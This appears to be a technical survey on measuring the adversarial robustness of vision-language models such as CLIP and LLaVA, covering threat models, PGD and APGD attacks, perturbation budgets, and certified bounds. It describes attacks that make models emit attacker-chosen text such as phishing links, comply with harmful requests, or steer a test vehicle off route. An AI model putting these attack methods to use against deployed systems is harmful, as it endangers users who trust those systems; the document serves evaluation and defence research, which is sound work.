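# Evaluating the adversarial robustness of multimodal models: attack budgets, step sizes and success criteria

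## What does a robustness score for a multimodal model measure?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. For models that take in both images and text, researchers usually report it as one number, such as the share of images the model still labels correctly under attack or the share of attempts in which an attacker obtained a chosen answer. The researchers run the attacks themselves, so the number depends on the model and on how much they allowed themselves to change the inputs, how well they searched for changes that would make the model fail, and what they counted as a failure.

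Work on the problem began with image classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues (2014) and Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) showed that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel it. Madry and colleagues (2018) then established projected gradient descent (PGD) as the standard attack and adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked inputs, as the most prominent defence.

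In 2023, three groups used image attacks against a newer kind of system, in which a large language model writes text about an image. According to *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024), Schlarmann and Hein (2023) used imperceptible changes to an image to make a model output an exact text of their choice, while Carlini and colleagues (2023) used much larger changes to make models comply with harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues (2023) crafted their images using the image features of openly available encoders. These images worked well on other open models but, according to *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026), had limited effect on closed commercial ones. Because the three groups had different goals, permitted different changes and had different access to the target, nobody could have ranked models by comparing the groups' success rates.

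### The models under attack

A vision-language model (VLM) is any model that relates images to text. The best-known is CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that map their inputs to vectors in one shared space. Its developers trained it on 400 million image-text pairs so that a picture and a fitting caption end up close together. To classify an image, the user writes one prompt per class ("A photo of a dog", "A photo of a cat"), encodes the prompts and the image, and picks the class whose text vector points most nearly the same way as the image vector. With φ for the image encoder, ψ for the text encoder and tₖ for the prompt of class k:

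predicted class = arg maxₖ cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ))

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The text vectors stay fixed, so the attacker only has to change the image until its vector is closer to a wrong prompt's vector than to the right one's. Schlarmann and colleagues found that the original CLIP had 74.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but 0.0% when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

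A generative VLM answers in text. *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual layout as an encoder, then a projector, then a decoder. In LLaVA, an open model that many robustness studies use, the encoder is the image half of CLIP. The projector is a small network that converts the image vectors into the same format as the language model's word inputs. The decoder is the language model, which processes the image and question together and writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. OpenFlamingo, another open model, has the same image encoder but a different language model, which uses the image features through extra attention layers.

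These systems use CLIP's encoder, so they inherit its weaknesses. Schlarmann and colleagues computed adversarial images against OpenFlamingo and tested them on LLaVA, whose captioning score fell from about 115 to 25.5 although the two models share only the encoder. Many defences therefore replace only the encoder. FARE, the defence Schlarmann and colleagues propose, retrains the CLIP image encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same vector as the clean one. The new encoder can then replace the original in LLaVA without further training.

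### Adversarial examples and threat models

Take an image x with correct label y and a classifier f. An image z is an adversarial example for x if

f(z) ≠ y and ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε, with z a valid image.

The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change, and ε is the perturbation budget. Three norms are common in the literature. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change made to any single pixel value, so ε = 4/255 allows every value in the picture to change by up to four brightness levels. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary geometric length of the change, the square root of the sum of squared differences. The ℓ0 norm counts how many entries changed, regardless of the amount, which makes it the natural choice for text, where the entries are tokens.

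Almost any small change to the image alters some word of a long caption from a generative VLM, but a caption that says "bicycle" instead of "bike" is not a failure. The evaluator therefore has to replace the first condition, f(z) ≠ y, with a success criterion such as the caption's score dropping below a threshold or the answer containing a particular string.

The norm and the budget are one part of the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong output, a targeted attack aims for one particular output, and a further family of attacks aims for harmful content. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients, while Dai and colleagues allow a black-box attacker only the model's outputs. A black-box attacker can send queries and adjust the attack, or can build it on a surrogate model and hope it transfers. A grey-box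 attacker knows part of the system, commonly the image encoder.

Papers use these labels differently, so a reader has to check what each paper means by them. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) call one of their settings black-box even though the attacker has the architecture, weights and gradients, and lacks only knowledge of the processing that the defender applies at run time. Under the definitions of Dai and colleagues, this would be a grey-box attack.

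### How PGD searches

Finding an adversarial example is an optimisation problem. The attacker needs a quantity to push up, and the usual choice is the loss that the model's developers pushed down in training. For a generative VLM with image x, prompt p and correct answer y made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it is

L(x, p, y) = − Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | y₁ … yⱼ₋₁, x, p)

where P is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. The loss is high when the model finds the correct answer improbable. For CLIP, the corresponding loss compares the similarity to the right prompt with the similarities to all the others.

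PGD raises this loss in small steps. Its update under an ℓ∞ budget is

xᵢ₊₁ = Π[ xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵢ, p, y)) ]

xᵢ is the image after i steps, and x₀ is the original image or a random point within the budget around it. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by α, the step size. The projection Π then returns the result to the permitted set by moving any value more than ε from the original to the edge of the budget, and any invalid brightness value back into the valid range.

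Suppose ε = 4/255 and α = 1/255. If the gradient for a pixel value stays positive, the value reaches its upper limit after four steps and stays there. Further steps change only the values whose gradient has switched sign. For a targeted attack, y is the text that the attacker wants, and a minus sign replaces the plus before α. For an ℓ2 budget, the update uses the gradient divided by its length instead of the gradient's sign.

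This procedure may not find the worst image within the budget. The loss surface of a large network is uneven, so a sequence of uphill steps can stall on a minor peak. A badly chosen step size makes this more likely, so many evaluations now use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version that adjusts its step size based on the progress of the loss. Some defences also distort the gradients that the attack follows, which is called gradient masking.

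### Two families of result

Evaluators report an attack's effect as either a robust score or an attack success rate (ASR). The robust score is the model's task score under attack, which is called robust accuracy for classification. The ASR is the share of attack attempts that met the success criterion.

The task score for captioning is usually CIDEr, which measures word overlap with several human captions, gives rarer phrases more weight, and can exceed 100. The score for questions about images is usually VQA accuracy, which compares the model's answer with those of several human annotators and gives full credit when enough of them match. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs with human captions, Schlarmann and colleagues recorded a CIDEr score of 115.5 for LLaVA-1.5 without attack and 3.1 at ε = 4/255. The model's accuracy on the VQAv2 question set fell from 74.5% to 0.0%.

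The two families can give very different impressions of one model. Schlarmann and colleagues also ran targeted attacks on LLaVA at ε = 4/255, with six target texts and 25 images for each. With the original CLIP encoder, the target text appeared in the output in all 150 attempts. With the FARE encoder trained at the same budget, it never appeared, an ASR of zero. But an untargeted attack at that budget cut the defended model's COCO score from 102.4 to 40.9. The model can be called robust against an attacker who wants it to print specific text, such as a phishing link, but the same label would considerably overstate its resistance to an attacker who only wants bad captions.

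### Why a measured score is an upper bound

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists for that image, and anyone with the model can check it. If the attack fails, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the search may have missed it.

The asymmetry has a simple formal statement. Write s(z) for the score that the model earns on input z. The true robust score for an image x is the lowest value of s(z) over every z within the budget. An attack delivers one such z, and the score there cannot be lower than the lowest. Taking the average over all test images gives

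measured robust score ≥ true robust score

for every attack, good or bad, provided the threat model and the success criterion stay fixed. A measured robust score is thus an upper bound on the true one, and by the same reasoning a measured ASR is a lower bound on what the best possible attacker would achieve. A weak attack makes the model look better than it is. It also follows that an evaluator who runs a second attack and keeps the worse result for each image can only bring the measured score down, closer to the truth.

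Malik and colleagues, for example, put several image encoders into LLaVA and attacked each resulting model twice at ε = 8/255, first with a single run of APGD and then with a multi-stage combination of APGD attacks. The table gives the average CIDEr score over two captioning datasets. Sim-CLIP is a defence similar to FARE, and AdvXLCLIP-L is an encoder trained at large scale on attacked images from the web.

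| Image encoder in LLaVA | No attack | Single APGD | Combined attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 30.3 | 11.2 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 |

The last two columns use the same models and budget, but the improved search removed two thirds of FARE's apparent robustness. The drop also varied between models. AdvXLCLIP-L scores 1.6 times as high as FARE under the single attack and 3.2 times as high under the combined ones. On OKVQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, FARE and Sim-CLIP scored almost the same under the single attack (22.92% and 22.96%) but differed under the combined attacks (8.08% and 12.80%). Each score is only an upper bound on a model's true robustness, and one bound may be much looser than another, so comparing scores does not establish which model is more robust. This also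 applies to the right-hand column, where a better attack could lower the scores again.

Results sometimes show this looseness. A true robust score cannot rise as ε grows, because every image allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. But Malik and colleagues report that undefended LLaVA's accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in images, was 6.2% at 4/255 and 6.52% at 8/255 under the single attack. If the test images were the same, the attack failed at the larger budget to find some adversarial images that it had found at the smaller one. The combined attacks reduced the score to zero.

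The inequality can fail, with the measured score falling below the true one, if the altered image exceeds the budget or if the judge (the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as a success) counts harmless outputs as successes. The bound also holds only for the images tested. Both Schlarmann and colleagues and Malik and colleagues attack 500 images per dataset, and on a sample of that size a robust accuracy of 30% has a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. This error is small compared with the differences in the table, but large enough to account for many of the one- or two-point gains that papers on defences report.

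### Certified bounds

A certificate gives a lower bound on the true robust score. It is a mathematical guarantee that no input within a stated distance changes the output, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. An attack on the same model, under the same norm and criterion, gives an upper bound, so the true score lies between the two.

The method that scales to large models is randomized smoothing. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, explain it as follows. Make many copies of the image, add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, run the classifier on all of them and return the majority answer. A small shift of the original image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and a slight shift cannot overturn a clear majority. If, in a choice between two classes, the majority class wins a share p of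 the noisy copies, the answer stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, a majority of 90% gives a certified radius of 0.64 and a majority of 99% gives 1.16. Since p comes from a finite sample, the evaluator inserts a cautious lower estimate, and the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence such as 99.9%. It also applies only to the smoothed system that takes the vote. The original model, run once on a single image, gets no guarantee.

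Certificates for VLMs exist for parts of the problem. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) provides them for CLIP as a classifier, without restarting certification from scratch whenever the user writes new class prompts. Xia and colleagues certify that the vector of the attacked image keeps a cosine similarity above 0.5 with that of the clean image. They also add a trained denoising module to CLIP to make it more stable under noise.

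They also attack the resulting encoder, so their figures give both a lower and an upper bound on the share of images that are robust. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the certificate covers 37.2% of images and neither PGD nor APGD breaks any, so the true share lies between 37.2% and 100%. The certificate covers only 0.8% of images at a budget of 0.75. At a budget of 8, far larger than any the certificate covers, 79.8% of images survive PGD but only 5.4% survive APGD, so an evaluation that used PGD alone would have greatly overstated the encoder's robustness.

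The certified distances are short compared with the perturbations used in the attack literature. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 4/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 6.1, whereas the average certified radius that Xia and colleagues obtain for CLIP is 0.455. Their guarantee also covers classification and image-text retrieval, which end in a simple comparison of vectors, but it does not cover the text of an answer generated by a language model.

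To certify generated text, Seferis and colleagues have LLaVA 1.6 answer a harmful request many times, with fresh noise on the image each time, and have a second model classify each answer as harmful or harmless. This turns open-ended generation into a two-way classification, so the formula above applies. The certificate then covers the harmful-or-harmless verdict, and only for changes to the image with the prompt held fixed. It also assumes that the classifier errs less than half the time and equally often in both directions. The second assumption matters because a classifier that tends to label harmful answers as harmless would inflate the certified radius. Certification with 1,000 noisy copies took about 38 seconds per input on four A100 processors. With 100 copies, it took 2.8 seconds and gave roughly 60% of the radius certified with 1,000.

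*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers text and image together. It shows that certifying each input separately does not certify the pair, since an attacker can stay within both limits and still flip the decision. The test model is LLaVA-Guard, a VLM that labels a text-image pair safe or unsafe. The attacker may append tokens to the prompt while changing the image within an ℓ2 budget.

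On 100 examples where at least one method could certify anything, the average image radius was 3.76 against an attacker who appends a single token. The radius is this large in good part because the smoothed system raises the alarm once the probability of an "unsafe" verdict passes 0.0046%, or about one noisy copy in 22,000. Such a sensitive rule keeps the alarm on under large changes, but it also causes more false alarms on harmless inputs. Certified accuracy was 38% at an image budget of 0.5 and three appended tokens, and almost zero from five tokens onwards. Against an attacker who may replace tokens anywhere in the prompt, the average certified budget was a third of a token.

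None of these methods certifies a CIDEr score or the accuracy of a free-text answer. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes certifying the whole chain, from fusing image and text to decoding the answer, as still a challenge. For the captioning and question-answering scores that most robustness papers report, evaluators have upper bounds from attacks but no useful lower bound.

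## How large a change to the image should the attacker be allowed?

An evaluator has to set the perturbation budget ε before running an attack. Published work on vision-language models uses ℓ∞ budgets ranging from half a brightness level to about 100 levels out of 255. Some authors choose a budget based on what a viewer can see, while others base it on earlier papers or on the point where their own attack stops improving.

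### The customary budgets

The smallest common budgets, 1/255 and 2/255, are mostly used to test CLIP as a classifier. Malik and colleagues used 1/255 to decide which encoders were worth building into LLaVA. They fitted a linear layer to map each encoder's output into CLIP's vector space, then attacked the resulting classifiers with ten steps of PGD. At such a small budget, weakly defended encoders can still label some images correctly, so researchers can use the test to rank them.

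Schlarmann and colleagues trained and tested at 2/255 and 4/255. They describe 4/255 as the standard for ImageNet, and they added 2/255 because adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, but less so at a smaller budget. Without an attack, LLaVA scores 109.9 on COCO with FARE trained at 2/255 and 102.4 with FARE trained at 4/255.

Later papers often copy such values so that readers can compare results. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, took both budgets from Schlarmann and colleagues. VEAttack needs only the image encoder. It changes the picture until the encoder's output points away from the output for the clean picture.

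The next step up is 8/255, which Malik and colleagues use as a harder test for encoders trained at 4/255. In *Chain of Attack*, Xie, Bie and colleagues (2024) call 8/255 the most common setting and credit it to a 2019 guide to robustness evaluation by Carlini and colleagues and a 2023 study of VLMs by Zhao and colleagues. Madry and colleagues had used it before both, for CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide.

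Transfer attacks are allowed larger changes because they lose much of their effect between the surrogate model and the target. Mei and colleagues allowed 8/255 between different versions of CLIP and 16/255 from CLIP to other encoders, following earlier transfer studies by Wei and colleagues (2022) and Chen and colleagues (2023). Even at 16/255, images computed on the original CLIP lowered the captioning score of Qwen-VL, which uses a different encoder, only from 138.5 to 131.2. Tests of whether an image can make a model comply with harmful requests allow even larger changes, up to 64/255 in the work of Schlarmann and colleagues.

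Two more papers use budgets outside this range. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) uses budgets of about one brightness level, and *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) allows about 25 levels.

| Work | ε as written | Brightness levels (of 255) | Reason given |
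|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues | 0.002 to 0.005 | 0.5 to 1.3 | Attack methods start to differ in this range |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | 2/255, 4/255 | 2, 4 | ImageNet standard (4/255); better clean performance (2/255) |
| Xie and colleagues | 8 | 8 | Most common setting; invisible change |
| Mei and colleagues, transfer | 8/255, 16/255 | 8, 16 | Earlier transfer attacks |
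| Zhang and colleagues | 0.1 | 25.5 | The attack gains little beyond it |

### Who will look at the image?

The best way to justify a budget is by the situation the test is meant to represent. Schlarmann and colleagues consider a third party who puts altered pictures on the web. An honest user shows one to a model, and the model answers with the attacker's text, perhaps a link to a phishing site. This only works if the user sees nothing wrong with the picture. Schlarmann and colleagues judge a change of 2/255 completely imperceptible, and think a user who pays close attention could notice 4/255.

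Xie and colleagues, however, wanted their changes to be invisible and chose twice that budget. The two judgements can both be right only for different pictures or viewers, because what people notice depends on the picture and the screen. Noise that disappears in foliage can show up in a blue sky. The victim never sees the original, so a slightly grainy photograph may raise no suspicion even if anyone could pick it out in a side-by-side comparison. Researchers could set a better limit than a customary ε by showing people clean and attacked pictures and counting how often they can tell which is which.

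A user who attacks a model with their own image doesn't need to hide the changes from anyone. An evaluator may still impose a budget to compare models under equal conditions, but a low success rate at 8/255 is weak evidence that such a user would fail.

When the test measures captions or answers about the image, the budget also has to be small enough that the original label or caption still fits the altered picture. Without a limit, an attacker could replace the dog in the picture with a cat, and a model that answered "cat" would be right. At 128/255, the attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no model could do better than guessing. This requirement doesn't apply to tests of harmful requests, because the picture has no correct caption to preserve.

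The driving study is harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who adds noise to the images from a car's camera. When they tested this on a real vehicle, adding the noise directly to the model's input, the vehicle left its route in seven of ten runs, compared with none without the attack. A person would easily see a change of 25 brightness levels on a screen, but it may go unnoticed in the car because nobody there needs to look at the camera images. However, an attacker who can write to the camera feed could also replace the whole frame. A limit of 25 levels fits this attacker only if another part of the system, such as an image monitor, would catch larger changes.

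### What the norm permits

The ℓ∞ norm limits each pixel value separately, so the total change grows with the number of values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 3 × 224² = 150,528 of them. If the attacker moves every value by the full ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is

√(d · ε²) = ε√d

With ε = 4/255 and √d ≈ 388, the length ε√d is 6.1. At 336 by 336 pixels, the input size of the newer LLaVA encoders, √d is 582 and the length is 9.1.

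The same ℓ2 budget therefore allows a different typical change per value at each resolution. Keeping a budget of 6.1 when moving from 224 to 336 pixels lowers that change from 4 brightness levels to about 2.7. The same ℓ∞ budget ε still sets the same limit on each value, but the attacker can change 2.25 times as many values at the larger size, so the threat is not quite the same either.

The two norms also permit different kinds of change. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing one value from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the squared ℓ2 norm of the perturbation. An ℓ2 budget of 6.1 therefore allows 37 such changes, enough to turn twelve black pixels white. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 rules out changes that large, but lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 4/255.

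A guarantee in one norm gives only a weak guarantee in the other. If no ℓ2 change of length up to R can alter a model's output on an image with d values, no ℓ∞ change of up to R/√d can alter it either, because an ℓ∞ change of size ε has an ℓ2 length of at most ε√d. The average certified ℓ2 radius of 0.455 that Xia and colleagues obtained for CLIP converts to an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.3 of a brightness level at 224 by 224 pixels. An ℓ2 certificate and an ℓ∞ attack on the same model therefore usually bound quite different quantities.

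### Between the picture and the model

A paper and its code can use the same number for different budgets, usually because the code applies the limit after normalising the image. CLIP's standard preparation scales pixel values to the range 0 to 1, subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation of roughly 0.27 in each colour channel. If an evaluator limits the change, ε, to 4/255 after this division, the original image can change by only 4 × 0.27, or about 1.1 brightness levels. The budget is then nearly four times too small, which makes the model look more robust than it is. To correct this, the evaluator has to divide ε by the standard deviation too, which gives a limit of about 0.058 on the normalised values.

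Differences in pixel scale cause similar errors. Xie and colleagues write their budget as 8, on a scale from 0 to 255, and Zhang and colleagues write theirs as 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the second budget is about three times as large as the first. Some models take pixel values from −1 to 1, where a limit of 4/255 amounts to only two brightness levels.

The budget can apply to the image before or after it is resized. Users upload files of many sizes, and the model's software shrinks or crops them to the size the encoder accepts. It is easier for an evaluator to alter the small array this produces, but someone who wants to deceive a viewer has to alter the file. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which cancels much of the fine-grained noise, and cropping removes some of the altered pixels. An attacker who knows the resizing method can compute gradients through it and plan for these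 losses. A model may therefore score as robust against altered files only because the evaluator left resizing out of the attack. A low score against altered arrays does not prove that an altered picture posted online would fool the model.

Ordinary image files also store brightness in whole levels, while an attack computes with decimals. Saving the attacked image rounds each value by up to half a level, which is minor at ε = 8/255 but half the budget at 1/255. Below 1/255, or about 0.0039, the only 8-bit file of the same size that stays within the budget is the original. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues use some budgets below this threshold, including 0.003 for their example pictures. Images altered within those budgets exist only as arrays of decimals. They can still show how a network reacts to small changes, but an attacker couldn't send them to a victim as ordinary 8-bit files of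 that size.

Evaluators can catch most of these errors by saving the attacked image in the format specified in the threat model, reloading it, measuring its largest difference from the original, and running the model on it with the usual preprocessing code. The score from this run is the one to report for an attacker who supplies image files.

### Sparse changes, patches and perceptual distances

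Some realistic changes are conspicuous or confined to part of the image. A sparse attack changes a few pixels by any amount, and its budget is the number of pixels it may change, an ℓ0 limit. A patch attack changes one connected region, which makes it the natural model for a sticker on a road sign or a poster behind a person. Its budget is the patch's share of the image area, and an evaluator also has to state where the patch may go. If the patch covers the object in question, it removes the evidence for the right answer, so a wrong answer doesn't indicate a weakness in the model.

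Patch budgets have no useful equivalent in ℓ∞. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels fills 2% of a 224-by-224 image. Changing every value in the patch by the full range produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of √(3 × 32²) ≈ 55, about nine times the largest possible at ε = 4/255, and the maximum possible ℓ∞ norm. Showing that adversarial training has made a model robust to faint noise therefore doesn't show that it is robust to patches, which needs a separate test.

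Perceptual distances are meant to measure what a viewer would notice. LPIPS, which Xie and colleagues use, passes the original and altered pictures through a trained neural network and compares the internal features. Perceptual distances are appealing because pixel norms can be very poor measures of visibility. For example, moving a detailed picture sideways by one pixel produces large ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances, though few people would see any difference.

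LPIPS is harder to use as a limit. PGD can keep the image within an ℓ∞ budget by clipping each value, but there is no such simple rule for a distance computed by a network, so the attacker has to add a penalty to the loss or search for an image within the limit. The network may also have adversarial examples of its own, so an attack could find a visibly altered image with a low distance. Xie and colleagues avoid both problems by limiting the attack in ℓ∞ and reporting LPIPS afterwards as a measure of image quality. This is a reasonable compromise for most evaluations because readers can still compare the ℓ∞ budget with those in other papers.

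### What happens as the budget grows

Mei and colleagues report that the damage from their encoder attack levels off at about 8/255. The table compares their LLaVA-1.5 scores with those from the white-box attack by Schlarmann and colleagues, which uses the whole model and the correct answers. The scores at 8/255 come from complete datasets and a shorter attack, so they are not strictly comparable with the others, which come from 500 images each.

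| Dataset and attack | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, encoder only | 115.5 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| COCO, white-box | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | – |
| TextVQA, encoder only | 37.1 | 13.8 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| TextVQA, white-box | 37.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | – |
| VQAv2, encoder only | 74.5 | 42.9 | 38.4 | – |
| VQAv2, white-box | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 | – |

On COCO, the score plateaus because it is already close to zero at 2/255. On TextVQA, the score levels off at 9 or 10 points under the encoder attack, but the white-box attack brings the same model to zero at half the budget, so the plateau comes from the encoder attack. Mei and colleagues suspect that the cause is the gap between the encoder's output and the features that finally reach the language model. Someone who saw only the encoder attack's curve could easily mistake the plateau for the lowest score any attack could reach.

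Xie and colleagues found that a larger budget helped their targeted transfer attack even less. They scored each model's answer by how similar its CLIP text vector was to that of the attacker's target text, on a scale up to 100. Increasing the budget from 8/255 to 32/255 raised this score by 0.2 to 0.8 points on five models. For LLaVA-7B, the score was 44.6 with clean images, 48.7 at 8/255 and 49.3 at 32/255. Image quality fell over the same range.

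The paper concludes that ε has to balance attack performance against the size of the change to the image. Quadrupling the budget from 8/255 increased similarity very little, which suggests there is hardly anything to balance above that level. However, an average can hide a change in the number of complete successes. The targeted success rate on LLaVA-7B was 14.5% at 8/255, and a few more full successes would barely move the average.

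### Choosing the budget to fit the attack

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues chose their range of allowed image changes by grid search. At the lower end, all attack methods left the answers similar in meaning, and at the upper end, the differences between methods became pronounced. Their own attack pushes the model's internal representations towards directions that its layers almost cancel out. They compared it with six others on 100 images and three models, using BERTScore, which rates how close in meaning the answers with and without the attack are.

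The new attack did best on all three models. Its BERTScore was up to 19.7% lower than the strongest competing attack's on Qwen2.5-VL, up to 7.5% lower on LLaVA-1.5 and up to 0.8% lower on Gemma 3. On LLaVA-1.5, this gap widened as the budget increased.

This range is a reasonable choice because all attacks fail when ε is close to zero and most succeed against an undefended model when ε is large, so differences between them can only appear in between. The experiment was meant to test an explanation of why models are vulnerable, which required a range where the methods could score differently.

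But the size of the lead then depends on a range chosen to show one. Readers can't assume the 7.5% holds at 4/255, where white-box attacks already bring LLaVA's question-answering scores to zero and a better attack has little left to gain. If the grid search and the final comparison used the same images, chance differences would inflate the lead further. Using separate images for the search would prevent this.

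Zhang and colleagues chose their budget differently. They tried six values from 0.01 to 0.4 and settled on 0.1 because their attack levelled off there. This choice can similarly favour the new method, because a rival attack that is still improving at 0.1 might catch up at a larger budget. At 0.1, their attack lowered the score of DriveLM, a driving model, from 56.6 to 39.6, while ordinary PGD lowered it to 42.5. That three-point lead could shrink at 0.2 if PGD gains more from the larger budget than their attack does.

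The choice of budget can also change how much a defence appears to help. Malik and colleagues tested whether adversarial training of LLaVA itself helps when the encoder is already robust. The gain in VQAv2 accuracy was 2.6 points at 2/255, 3.2 at 4/255 and 5.2 at 8/255. On COCO, the gains at the same budgets were 3.9, 4.0 and 3.1 CIDEr points. A paper that reported only VQAv2 at 8/255 would show twice the benefit of one that reported only VQAv2 at 2/255, though both would be accurate. Authors can avoid most suspicion of picking a favourable budget by taking their budgets from the threat model, or from the papers they compare against, before they see any results.

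### "Robust" at one budget

Tests of FARE show how much a claim of robustness can depend on the attack budget. Schlarmann and colleagues ran targeted attacks with 10,000 APGD iterations each. At 2/255, all of them failed against both FARE and TeCoA, an earlier defence by Mao and colleagues that trains CLIP on labelled images. At 4/255, the attacks still failed against encoders trained at that budget, but against those trained at 2/255 they succeeded three times in 150 attempts for FARE and five for TeCoA.

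Malik and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with the same number of iterations, on 25 images with three target captions each. The published version of FARE takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so they retrained it at 4/255 for images of 336 by 336. The retrained encoder only partly resisted attacks at 4/255, the lower of the two budgets they tested. At 8/255, again twice the training budget, the targeted attacks largely succeeded.

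The result at 8/255 does not contradict the 2024 paper, which made no claim about that budget. The partial failure at 4/255 is more surprising. The larger input, which gives the attacker more than twice as many values to change, could have contributed, as could the retraining and the choice of target texts. The two papers do not show which of these was responsible. Describing FARE as "robust to targeted attacks" leaves out the budget and the resolution, which decided the outcome.

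For undefended models, the choice of budget hardly matters over the usual range. LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder output the attacker's text in every attempt even at 2/255. Its robustness is already near zero at the smallest budget most papers test, so comparing undefended models requires changes of about one brightness level or less. For defended models, the informative budgets are those around the training budget and above it.

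### One value or a whole curve?

Reporting the score at many budgets would reveal most of these dependencies, and the strongest reason to do it is that rankings can reverse. Schlarmann and colleagues built FARE and TeCoA encoders, both trained at 2/255, into OpenFlamingo and averaged the scores over four datasets. Under attacks at 2/255, FARE scored 19.7 and TeCoA 17.9, but at 4/255 FARE scored 11.9 and TeCoA 13.3. These differences are small for samples of 500 images per dataset, but the reversal is clearer in their ImageNet classification results. TeCoA trained at 2/255 had 62.3% accuracy under attacks at 2/255 and 37.3% at 4/255, while TeCoA trained at 4/255 had 60.6% and 44.3%.

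A curve also helps to check the attack. If the model's score rises with ε, or stays well above chance when the budget is large enough to erase the image, this is a sign that the attack's search failed.

The main argument against a curve is the computing time it takes. Mei and colleagues estimate that the white-box attack takes 42 hours for COCO on one graphics processor at a single budget. Six budgets would take more than ten days, for one model and one dataset. An evaluator with limited computing time may have to weaken the attack to test more budgets, and six loose upper bounds are less useful than one tight one. A curve also lets readers cite whichever part suits them, which is harder with a single agreed budget.

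A customary value such as 4/255 is arbitrary in origin but also useful, because it lets researchers compare a new defence with older ones without rerunning them all. But if everyone also trains at that value, the test covers only the changes that the defence was trained on. A model that fails just outside that range can then get the same score as one that degrades gradually as the changes grow.

For most studies, two or three budgets fixed in advance are enough, provided that one is the value the scenario requires and another is about twice the training budget. The evaluator can also avoid much of the computation by starting with the smallest budget, since a picture that has already made a classifier fail needs no further attack at larger budgets. For captions, the evaluator keeps the lowest score found so far for each picture, so that the measured score cannot rise with ε, and uses the remaining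 time to run the strongest attacks on the pictures that still score well.

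## How can limits be set when text or sound is attacked as well?

A pixel can be changed by a single brightness level, but a sentence can't be changed by such a small amount, because altering it means inserting, deleting or replacing words from a fixed vocabulary. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HQA-VLAttack*, point out that a language model may fill the gap in "I … you" with "love" or "hate". Either result differs from "I adore you" by one word, but only "love" keeps the meaning.

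A small image budget keeps the original label valid, but a limit of one changed word may not. If an attacker changes the caption "a dog on a beach" to "a cat on a beach", a search engine that stops returning the dog photograph is working properly. An evaluator who looks only at the ranking would still count this as a successful attack, so the measured attack success rate is no longer a lower bound.

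### One word and 2/255

Most studies that attack image and text together use image-text retrieval, where a model ranks captions by how well they fit an image, or images by how well they fit a caption. An attack usually counts as successful if the correct match is no longer ranked first.

Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, limited the image change to 2/255, with ten steps of PGD, and the text change to one replaced token. These limits are still customary. The paper gives its step size as 1.25, without a unit. Its method, Co-Attack, coordinates the two changes, for instance by pushing the altered image's vector away from the altered text's, whereas the usual baseline, Sep-Attack, computes them independently. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, kept both limits and the ten steps, with a step size of 0.5/255.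 Their attack, SGA, uses several captions and rescaled copies of each image so that the altered inputs transfer better to other models. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, use the same limits.

These attacks alter the text with BERT-Attack, which uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. BERT-Attack hides each word of the caption in turn and selects the one whose absence changes the caption's vector most. BERT then generates possible replacements for that word, and the attack keeps the most damaging one.

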